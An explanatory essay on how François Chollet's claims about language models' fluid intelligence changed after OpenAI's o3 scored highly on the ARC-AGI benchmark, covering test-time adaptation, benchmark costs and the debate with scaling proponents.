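# François Chollet's change of view after o3: fluid intelligence and test-time adaptation

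## What did Chollet mean when he said language models had almost no fluid intelligence?

François Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a library for building neural networks, and worked at Google until late 2024. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy, to test whether a machine can handle problems it has not seen before. For five years the leading AI models did badly on it, and Chollet took their failure as evidence that they stored skills but could not create new ones. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power, and he called the result a breakthrough. Whether he had changed his mind depends on his earlier claims, which were more specific than "language models can't reason" and not entirely consistent.

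Chollet was criticising large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a huge mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a vast body of text through the network and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. The numbers normally stay fixed after the model is released. The period when a trained model is working on a user's question is called test time, or inference, and much of Chollet's argument rests on the fact that an ordinary LLM of early 2024 did not change during it.

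### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticized AI researchers for treating a higher score on a task such as chess as progress towards intelligence. The inference is reasonable for people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. But the developers of a chess program may have written the knowledge in by hand, or trained the program on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge, which he called priors, or with training data. He concluded that no single task can prove a machine is intelligent, however well the machine does it, unless the task is to learn many different kinds of new skills.

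Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill over some range of tasks, with more credit when new situations are further from anything the system has already seen. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, even though their skill is equal. That judgment would have to be revised if the first program's designer had written half the strategy into it beforehand. The formal version of the definition uses units from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In his keynote at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle in August 2024, Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio. Testers have to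 control for priors and experience because the ratio divides by them.

The 2019 paper connects this to Raymond Cattell's older distinction in psychology between crystallised intelligence (the abilities a person has built up, such as reading) and fluid intelligence (what the person uses when those abilities don't help). In Chollet's later talks, "fluid intelligence" means the ability to build a new solution to an unfamiliar problem. The problem should be new to both the system and its developers, since otherwise the developers may have done the thinking. This is much harder to check for a model trained on most of the internet than for a chess program.

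### An ARC puzzle

The puzzles in the 2019 set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, are designed to require almost no prior knowledge or experience. Chollet explained the format to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, each made up of an input grid and its output grid, followed by a test input for which the solver must produce the output. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours and a language model usually gets as digits. The solver needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as an understanding of objects, counting, simple geometry and symmetry, which a small child already has.

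Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than the real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
First pair            Second pair           Test
0 2 0     0 2 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 5     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 2 0       3 0 0  →  3 0 0       0 4 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 2 0       0 0 0     3 0 0       0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The first pair fits several rules. The colour might fill its whole column, or the top row might repeat all the way down. The second pair rules out both, because the cell above the 3 stays empty and the top row has nothing in it to repeat. The remaining rule is that a coloured cell fills the cells below it, down to the bottom edge. The test grid has two coloured cells instead of one, in colours that neither demonstration used, but the rule still gives an answer, with 0 0 5 in the top row and 0 4 5 in each of the two rows below.

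*PotARCin* (2026), a study of how well solvers can reuse the rules they infer, makes the link to the 2019 definition explicit by treating the demonstrations as the experience and the rule as the skill. A solver learns the rule entirely within one puzzle, from two or three examples, and the next puzzle needs a different rule.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than a million dollars for open solutions. Entrants get two guesses per puzzle and limited computing, and are scored on a private set of 100 puzzles (Knoop and Chollet, 2024, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*). Keeping the set private matters because LLMs train on GitHub, the code-sharing website where the public puzzles are posted. Chollet told Patel that average online workers scored about 85%, and he said at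 AGI-24 that two testers had each solved 97 or 98% of the private set.

### "Memorize, fetch, apply"

Chollet explained the low machine scores by describing how he thought LLMs work internally. He gave the full explanation in the June interviews, but did not call it "memorize, fetch, apply" until December 2024, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

He argued that during pretraining a network repeatedly encounters the same transformations of text, such as plain prose into verse or a sum into its answer. It has too few adjustable numbers to store every instance, so it compresses them into millions of small reusable programs. Because these are smooth mathematical functions rather than lines of code, the model can blend them. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast, also in June, that a model able to write like Shakespeare and like a pirate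 can write like a Shakespearean pirate. At test time, the model uses the prompt to look up the nearest program, or a blend of near ones, and runs it on the input.

Chollet gave examples of LLMs failing when they relied on memorized patterns. A Caesar cipher encodes a message by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He told Patel that LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, even though the procedure is the same. When asked whether one kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers is heavier, early ChatGPT models replied that they weigh the same, because that is the answer to the well-known trick question. Companies would patch such errors by training on corrected replies, one kind of question at a time. By October 2024 he had developed this into the hypothesis that performance depends only on how familiar a task is,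 not on how complex it is.

This would also explain why bigger models kept doing better on other tests. If a model can store solution templates for an exam's problems in advance, then more data and a larger network mean more templates and a higher score. The same growth should help very little on ARC-AGI, since no template for a puzzle exists until somebody works it out. The dripping rule above takes a few lines of Python. Chollet argued to Patel that because the programs are so simple, a model that could put together even short new programs ought to solve these puzzles. Some people blamed the format and said that LLMs cannot see grids. Chollet replied that an LLM trained further on some of the puzzles copes well with small variations of them, so reading the grid is not the obstacle.

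The scores he relied on looked bad for scaling. In ARC Prize's account, GPT-3 got 0% in 2020, GPT-4 got close to 0, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, while crude enumeration of possible programs, without any learning, could reach up to 50%. Both sides of this comparison make his argument look somewhat stronger than it was. The 50% comes from pooling every puzzle that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved; the winner scored 19%, according to Knoop and Chollet. And GPT-4o was not the best LLM of 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 21% on the public leaderboard. Chollet acknowledged that result at AGI-24, four months before o3, and said he did not know whether it came from memorised patterns or from a kernel of real reasoning. If it was the second, he added, one might scale the kernel up and eventually get to general intelligence, though he plainly doubted it.

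Patel's main complaint was that Chollet's account could explain any result. Google had reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, given a grammar and dictionary of a language with fewer than 200 speakers, could translate into it. Chollet supposed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation," Patel told him. The objection was fair, because nobody could list the templates in a model, so Chollet could explain any success by saying the model had fetched one. But ARC-AGI made his claim testable, because he had committed himself in advance to predicting that the models would fail it and would have trouble explaining away a pass.

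### How close to zero?

Before o3, Chollet came closest to saying "almost no fluid intelligence" in his conversation with Carroll, released on 24 June 2024. He said LLMs "have non-zero intelligence but it's extremely low", and he thought his three-year-old was vastly more efficient. On 6 November, six weeks before o3, the Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) podcast released a long interview with him, *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024). Its description gave his view as "near-zero intelligence", in quotation marks. Neither phrase includes "fluid", but he was clearly talking about fluid intelligence.

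At other times Chollet said that language models had no fluid intelligence at all. Earlier in the same conversation with Carroll, he said that a fitted model which then stays frozen "has no intelligence", and in October he said that an LLM "cannot adapt to the slightest amount of novelty". He continued to make both claims after o3. In his December post, he wrote that there was "no fluid intelligence at play" in the older models. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced in January, he wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 shows a "near-total inability to adapt" and passing it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence".

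Any real adaptation by an LLM would refute the claim that LLMs have no fluid intelligence. If Chollet meant that they have a little, the argument is about how much, and about whether more pretraining increases it. When Patel suggested that models were on the early part of a spectrum that people also occupy, Chollet replied, "I think so." He seems to have settled on the view that LLMs have a little fluid intelligence, and he also claimed that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but "the same degree of generalization".

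### What he thought would close the gap

His preferred remedy was program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that fits given examples. In its discrete form, a computer starts with a small set of basic operations (for grids, "rotate" or "fill", for example) and tries combinations until one reproduces all the demonstrations. Two or three examples can be enough, which is what ARC-AGI supplies, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as programs get longer. Neural networks need large amounts of data but are good at quick guesses. Chollet wanted to use them inside a program search to suggest which step to try next and judge whether a half-built program looked promising. He compared this to a chess player who calculates only the lines that intuition suggests.

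He also praised a second approach, which used an LLM. Jack Cole, then a leading ARC competitor, had reached 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), tiny for the time. Cole's system trained the model a little further on each test puzzle before answering it. Chollet told Patel that without this step, such a model got 1 or 2%. He called it "effectively a form of program synthesis", because the extra training assembles stored pieces into a pattern that fits the task, and he said that LLMs were missing the ability to learn at test time. So in June 2024 he already thought that a language model that adapted while working might succeed. He was less enthusiastic about the other part of Cole's method, pretraining on millions of artificially generated ARC-style puzzles.

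Chollet said that training on generated puzzles would not count, because a developer who generates enough of them will eventually cover much of the hidden test by accident. As he put it, "with enough scale, you can always cheat". He thought more ordinary pretraining would also fail, because it only enlarges the model's store of programs. He told Carroll that developers had already run out of fresh text, and that GPT-5, which he expected around the end of 2024, would be "a big disappointment".

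Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% on the benchmark within a year. Asked whether such a score would put the field on track for artificial general intelligence, he answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was new relative to its training data.

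Patel reported that his friends who believed in scaling did not think scale was sufficient either. They expected to add reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) and more computation at test time, which they regarded as fairly simple work on top of a large pretrained model. Chollet disagreed about the difficulty. He said the addition was "everything", not a technical detail, and that scaling up the memory was the easy part. The two sides were closer on what was missing than their rhetoric suggested, but they disagreed about which ingredient deserved the credit and how hard the missing one would be to build.

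In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an LLM trained to write out long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, using extra computing at test time. In October Knoop described it as searching and backtracking over its reasoning, and called it "the biggest genuine generalization improvement in a commercial AI model" since GPT-2 in 2019. But he still classed it with the old approach, as a way of "putting more things into the pre-training distribution", and counted it among the systems that could not beat ARC. It had scored 21%, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chollet, speaking after him at the same event, said that one "cannot purely scale the current approach" and recommended discrete program search. Ryan Greenblatt had already scored 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, which fitted that advice fairly well. Although o1 was not simply a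 bigger GPT-4, it fitted neither of the remedies Chollet had described, because it searched in ordinary language, without running programs or retraining on the puzzle.

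## What did o3 achieve, and what exactly did Chollet revise?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before releasing a model of that name, and let ARC Prize test it in advance. ARC Prize used the 400 puzzles in its public evaluation set and 100 semi-private puzzles, which it has never published but must send over the internet to the companies whose models it tests. A third set stays entirely offline, and because OpenAI's models run only on OpenAI's computers, o3 could not be tested on it or compete for the grand prize.

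At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 with either 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, took a sample to be an independent attempt from the same prompt. She explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that the most common answer became o3's answer. The table gives the results as ARC Prize now reports them, with tokens per sample calculated from its totals. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.

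| Set | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Total cost | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 | $2,680 | $26 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 | $760,000 | $1,900 |

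The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. The estimate for the cheaper semi-private run started at $20 a puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize raised it to $200, using the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, and in December 2025 it switched to the lower price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. It seems to have missed the row that lists $66,772, which is ten times the original $6,677 that Willison recorded at the time. At $80 per million, that row's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900. For comparison, ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

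On the semi-private set, o3 generated about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. By ARC Prize's count, the larger run used about 172 times as much computing as the smaller one, and all of the extra went to more attempts. This raised the score by 11.8 points, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle solved at the table's prices.

More votes help only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose it finds the right grid in 30% of attempts and its wrong grids are all different. The right grid may lose a vote of six, but it will almost certainly win a vote of a thousand. If 40% of attempts instead agree on the same wrong grid, a thousand votes make that mistake more certain. A single correct grid among o3's 1,024 samples would therefore not have been enough to win the vote, and six samples already showed most of what o3 could do.

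### What Chollet wrote

In his post for ARC Prize, Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He argued that handling a new task requires reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a program for that task. He wrote that LLMs had plenty of functions but had long lacked the ability to recombine them, and that "the o series of models fixes that".

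The o series includes o1, which Knoop had still counted as an extension of the old approach in October. Chollet now treated o1's lead over GPT-4o as an early sign of the same change.

Chollet suggested that o3 works by searching through possible chains of thought. Each chain describes steps for solving the puzzle, so a new chain is in effect a new program, written in English and carried out by the model itself. He supposed that a second model scored the chains and guided the search. He called all this speculation, and some researchers doubted that o3 searched at all. Part of his evidence was that o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the total covers 1,024 separate attempts.

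By Chollet's own account, o3 differed in two ways from the program search he had been recommending. First, its plans were written in English, so a computer couldn't run them on the demonstrations to see whether they gave the right grids, as it can with a Python program. A model had to judge the plans instead, and its judgment may go wrong on unfamiliar problems. Second, Chollet thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had learned to play by itself.

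Chollet denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI). It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. He added that ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturated, because low-compute contest entries, combined, could already score 81% on its private set.

Chollet narrowed his claim on 6 January 2025, in the statement about "non-zero fluid intelligence" that Willison reproduced. He wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could design, and that passing it "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". He had been more optimistic the previous June, when he told Patel that a score of 80% would "quite possibly" put the field on track for AGI.

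Chollet revised his assessment of the best AI systems, from little or no fluid intelligence to definitely some. He had doubted that an LLM would reach 80% within a year, but o3 did so after six months, if it counts as an LLM. He did not revise his account of the older models, and he wrote in the December post that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results.

### Three ways to adapt at test time

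Chollet already had a category for o3, "test-time adaptation". *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any method by which a model adjusts to a task while working on it, either by searching for a solution or by training further. In practice it takes three forms.

Search over chains of thought leaves the network's numbers unchanged. The model reads the demonstrations as rows of digits, writes down a possible rule, works out what it would produce and compares that with the given output. On the dripping puzzle above, it might start with the rule that a colour fills its whole column, find that this fails on the second pair, and try filling downwards instead. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so a failed guess can influence the next one. The developer can also run many chains and choose between their answers, as OpenAI did.

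Test-time training changes the numbers themselves. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, give a clear recipe:

1. Hide one demonstration's output and treat that pair as a practice test, with the other pairs as examples. Repeat for each pair.
2. Make more practice tests by rotating or flipping the grids and swapping colours. If every grid in the dripping puzzle is turned on its side, colours run sideways, which is a different rule but a consistent one.
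3. Train the model briefly on up to 250 of these practice tests, adjusting only a small add-on to the network.
4. Answer several transformed versions of the real test, undo the transformations and take a vote.
5. Throw the add-on away before the next puzzle.

This raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on 80 puzzles from 5% to 29%. The baseline had already been trained on artificial ARC-style puzzles, so the improvement came from the work done on each test puzzle. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the full public set.

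Program synthesis, the approach that Chollet had favoured, expresses candidate rules as code. Greenblatt's system ran each program on the demonstrations, and GPT-4o then tried to repair the most promising failures. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes test-time training as closely related to program synthesis. Program search builds long combinations from a few basic operations, while test-time training makes shallow combinations from the huge number of functions inside a pretrained network.

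Before o3 appeared, these methods had helped raise the contest's best score on the private set from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, set that record, but the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% and published their code. Both teams used test-time training and had up to twelve hours on a single graphics processor to solve 100 puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues reported that no system that predicted grids directly without adapting had passed 11%, presumably on the private set, since they also list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set. They expected every leading AI system to adopt program synthesis or similar search methods within one to two years, and Chollet thought OpenAI had already done so with o3.

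The top three entries in the 2025 contest still relied on test-time training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the winner scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of what test-time training contributes. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck varied the amount of training before and during the test for two tiny models, with 18 million and 7 million parameters. About twenty times more training on each test puzzle improved the ARC-AGI-1 score in every comparison, whereas more pretraining sometimes lowered it. The larger model solved 35.5% of the puzzles with no pretraining and 40% with the best pretraining they tried. They ran each setting only once, but the gains from test-time training were mostly too large and regular to be chance.

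### Did o3 show any fluid intelligence?

o3 may have scored well partly because it had practised on similar puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, which is 300 puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) replied that the training puzzles are meant for learning basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, much as a pupil learns the symbols of arithmetic before solving equations. It added that each test puzzle still needs its own rule.

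The contest results support that reply. Entrants in 2024 could practise on 400,000 artificial puzzles, and none scored above 55.5%, though their models were far smaller. Chollet had said that using such puzzles would amount to cheating. Mitchell saw no sign that OpenAI had used them, but she could not be certain. Even so, o3's training makes it unfair to compare its score with GPT-4o's 5%, because GPT-4o had no such preparation and nobody knows how much of the 70-point gap came from practice.

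Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, of the Lab42 institute in Davos, which ran earlier ARC contests, object to the test itself. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argue that every ARC puzzle has the same underlying form: the solver combines a few operations from a small fixed stock and can check any combination against the demonstrations before answering. A system with enough computing power can therefore keep trying combinations until one fits. Most problems outside ARC don't allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink, and often the hardest part of a problem is working out how to describe it at all. They conclude that o3 succeeded through knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence.

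Mass trial does not easily explain o3's score on the cheaper run. Six attempts of 56,000 tokens come to about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. If stating and checking one rule takes 500 tokens, which is probably too low an estimate, o3 could have tried fewer than 700 rules per puzzle, and it scored 75.7%. Greenblatt's system tried thousands of programs per puzzle and scored 43%. Chollet and colleagues estimated that it would need about 100 million per puzzle to reach 85%. Whatever its method, o3 chose well among possible rules for unfamiliar puzzles, which is a large part of what Chollet means by fluid intelligence. Pfister and Jud's argument about scope is stronger. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 shows ability on neatly framed problems with examples to check against, and that ability may not carry over to other problems.

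Other critics pointed to the amount of text o3 produced. At the high setting, it wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle, or some 43 million words, on puzzles that many people solve within minutes. Mitchell at first called this brute force and said that it defeated the purpose of the benchmark. She later replaced that term with "heuristic search", since a trained model was choosing what to try. The lower setting only partly addresses the criticism about length, because o3 still wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, or 250,000 words.

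Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence divides skill by priors and experience. Text written while thinking is neither, so strictly its cost doesn't count against o3. But ARC Prize evidently took the objection seriously, because it has reported a cost with every score since o3's.

Mitchell's deeper question was whether models like o3 find the same rules that people find. She and her colleagues later tested the released o3 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, and asked it to state each rule as well as draw the grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 got 77% of the grids right from text, against 73% for people working from images. But the rules stated by o3 and two other models matched the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did. In one puzzle, the solver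 had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test. The model still worked out a rule for a new puzzle, however strange, so the finding counts against humanlike abstraction more than against Chollet's modest claim of "non-zero" fluid intelligence.

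Scores can also understate what a model can do. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), Mikel Bober-Irizar found that o3 beat the average person on small grids and did worse on large ones, while grid size made no difference to people. o3 probably fell short partly because it had trouble reading large grids, an explanation Chollet had earlier dismissed for LLMs' failures.

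None of these objections shows that o3 has no fluid intelligence. They are more effective against the stronger wording in ARC Prize's March 2025 announcement, which said that systems like o3 had gone from "zero to one" and that beating ARC-AGI-1 shows a "binary level" of fluid intelligence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 14% on the semi-private puzzles, and Chollet had told Carroll that LLMs had a little intelligence. Those facts fit a large increase in fluid intelligence better than a change from none to some.

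### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 differed from the model ARC Prize had tested, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The released model could read images, had less computing available at test time, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the web.

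The released version of o3 scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize gave no official score. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 1.9% at low and 2.9% at medium. Chollet and colleagues do not consider scores below 5% on that test meaningful. ARC Prize had estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the low setting, and perhaps 15 to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

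The released model partly supports Chollet's claim. It scored 53% without direct training on the puzzles, about ten times GPT-4o's score, so practice cannot explain the whole jump. But 53% is well short of ARC Prize's 85% target and not far above the 49% of private puzzles that the crude program searches of 2020 solved between them. If OpenAI had shown only this model, Chollet could hardly have said that an AI system had passed his test. His strongest evidence still comes from a model that the public has never been able to use. OpenAI changed the training, the computing and the product tuning all at once, so outsiders cannot tell which of these changes lowered the score.

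## Was this a concession to scaling or a vindication of Chollet?

Chollet presented o3 as the arrival of something he had been asking for, never as a refutation of his views. People who expected general intelligence to come mainly from more compute and data saw an LLM passing the test he had used as evidence against LLMs. Chollet was right that a bigger GPT-4 would not have passed it, but he was less accurate about what kind of system would pass and how hard it would be to build.

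### The case that he conceded

Throughout his June 2024 interview with Patel, published as *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, Chollet used ARC-AGI to answer arguments for scaling. When Patel suggested that bigger models were getting better at learning new things, Chollet replied that if so, "LLMs would do really well on ARC puzzles". Six months later, an LLM, o3, did do well on them. It also passed the 80% mark that Chollet had said he would like to see from "an LLM-type model", though only at its expensive setting and after training on public ARC puzzles.

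Scaling proponents had even described the method. Patel's friends expected developers to add reinforcement learning for reasoning within a couple of years. Chollet thought the machinery for deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part", and Knoop expected the puzzles to last for years. OpenAI released o1 three months after the June interview and announced o3 three months after that. It had presumably begun the work well before the interview, so the job was harder than those dates suggest. Still, Patel's friends had correctly identified what was missing, and if anything they overestimated how long it would take to add.

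Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote more bluntly in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that ARC-AGI would be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale".

Chollet responded to o3 by putting it in a different category from the GPT family. He wrote in his ARC Prize post that it "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". A critic could fairly say that no LLM could prove him wrong under this classification, because any LLM that adapts to new problems stops counting as one.

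People who discussed the announcement online that week disagreed more about how to label the result than about the result itself. One reader, whom Chollet's arguments against LLMs had largely persuaded, noticed that he had not admitted error but thought his praise for o3 was just as significant. Another replied that the scaling debate had always been about parameters and pretraining, so calling o3 a win for scale was a rhetorical trick. The first reader accepted that Chollet might still be right about scaling, and suggested that critics could instead accuse him of exaggerating how far off the necessary ideas were, which is a narrower charge and the one that holds up best.

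Chollet also called the result surprising, when he could easily have dismissed it because o3 had trained on ARC puzzles. He wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." This is the closest he came to saying he had been wrong, and it implies that everyone else had been wrong too.

He gave no date for AGI in that post, so it doesn't show whether o3 led him to expect AGI sooner. He wrote instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

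### The case that o3 vindicated him

Chollet had been criticizing a particular recipe, in which developers make the same kind of network bigger, train it on more text and then freeze it. In December he wrote that nobody could "throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", and that o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything". He could also point to his praise in June for Jack Cole's test-time training. On this account, the score rose sharply with a system that adapted to each puzzle, after years in which larger models had barely raised it.

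Chollet (2025) developed the argument in *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*, a talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School in San Francisco on 16 June. By then he had a better comparison than GPT-4. In February 2025, after announcing o3, OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, a much larger model without o3's long reasoning. It scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's report of the talk, *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet compared this with scores above 95% for people. Since GPT-4.5 came later than o3, its age can't explain the low score, which is good evidence that pretraining alone was still a slow way to improve on these puzzles.

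Chollet described 2024 as the year the field turned to test-time adaptation, and said that ARC scores did not move significantly until then. To explain why the usefulness of ordinary LLMs did not impress him, he contrasted two founders of AI research. In Chollet's telling, Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do tasks that people already do, while John McCarthy wanted them to solve problems for which nobody had prepared them. Chollet sides with McCarthy, so a model can automate a great deal of work and still rate low on his measure.

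Chollet thought work remained after o3. In the talk, he still planned to use program search guided by a neural network, now with a library where the system would save useful new program pieces for later problems. He had founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build it. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, an invited talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

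It is hard to call this a vindication, because the scaling proponents Chollet was arguing with did not hold the view he refuted, as Patel had told him in June. Chollet would reply that the industry behaved as if pretraining were enough. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) describes pure pretraining as the dominant industry story until the summer of 2024, and reports that investors put about $20 billion into new LLM startups in 2023 and 2024, against $200 million for what it calls AGI startups. Those figures don't show that investors expected pretraining to be enough, since a company building LLMs could also add reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did.

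### The same quarrel in June 2024

The argument over what counts as an LLM began before o3. Within days of the Patel interview, Greenblatt reported scoring 50% on 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set with GPT-4o. The model wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and Greenblatt's software ran them on the demonstrations. He then gave GPT-4o the output of the 12 most promising programs, and it wrote about 3,000 attempted repairs. Without the repairs, the score was 37%. The project took him six days and used over a thousand times more compute per puzzle than earlier work on the benchmark.

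Greenblatt argued that Chollet had to give up one of three claims:

- A score of 50% on ARC-AGI requires at least a little learning during the test.
- Choosing among about 6,000 programs does not amount to learning.
- LLMs never learn during the test.

He gave up the claim that LLMs never learn. Six thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have learned something about each puzzle from its demonstrations before it started writing. He thought this learning was real but much weaker than a person's. Chollet could respond that GPT-4o only retrieved fragments that happened to be close, and that the search then found the solution. But the model had to retrieve different fragments for each puzzle based on two or three examples, which is at least a little of what Chollet calls fluid intelligence.

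The dispute then turned to what to call Greenblatt's solution. One critic said it was an LLM with scaffolding and program search around it, not an LLM solution. Greenblatt answered that by the same reasoning people never went to the moon, because it took people plus culture, organisations and science. Chollet thought an LLM with a code interpreter was obviously "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did. He had not changed his criteria, since he had already called adding a code interpreter "legitimate" when Patel described an early version of the idea to him during the interview.

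Greenblatt objected that if any use of Python makes a system neurosymbolic, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods has little content. Someone else in the exchange pointed out that the claim could still be refuted by an LLM that took the puzzles as prompts, returned the finished grids directly, and scored high. Six months later, o3 apparently did this. So LLMs did not need an outside program to do well on ARC-AGI-1, though they may need one for harder problems.

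Greenblatt had also given a 70% chance that three top engineers with $10 million of compute, a year, and the ability to train GPT-4o further could beat typical online workers on the public test puzzles for less than $100 per puzzle. He guessed that such workers would score about 70%, and gave the engineers a 35% chance of reaching 85%. o3's cheaper run passed 70% on the semi-private puzzles for well under $100 per puzzle. OpenAI may have spent far more and started from a different model, so this doesn't show whether his forecast was right, but it was a better guide to the next six months than Chollet's scepticism.

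### How o3 worked

Chollet's claim to have predicted o3 depends partly on how o3 worked. He had guessed that it used something like AlphaZero's tree search. In a tree search over reasoning, a system writes several possible next steps, has an evaluator model score them, continues from the best one, and returns to an earlier branch if that path fails. This would be close to the neural-guided program search he had recommended, except that the steps would be written in English rather than code.

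Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the guess was misguided. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he described o3 as a single language model that writes one long chain of thought at a time, with a vote over the answers at the end. OpenAI's staff gave the same account. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote on the day OpenAI announced o3 that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training.

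Two weeks earlier, Lambert had explained how this could happen in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). In his account, the developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or code with tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer. If the answer is right, training makes similar chains more likely. If the model keeps failing, another model can find where the reasoning went wrong and suggest a better next step. Over many rounds, the model learns habits that lead to right answers. When Lambert's team trained their own model this way for longer than usual, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. Most of the search then happens during training. At test time the model just keeps writing, though it can drop one idea and try another.

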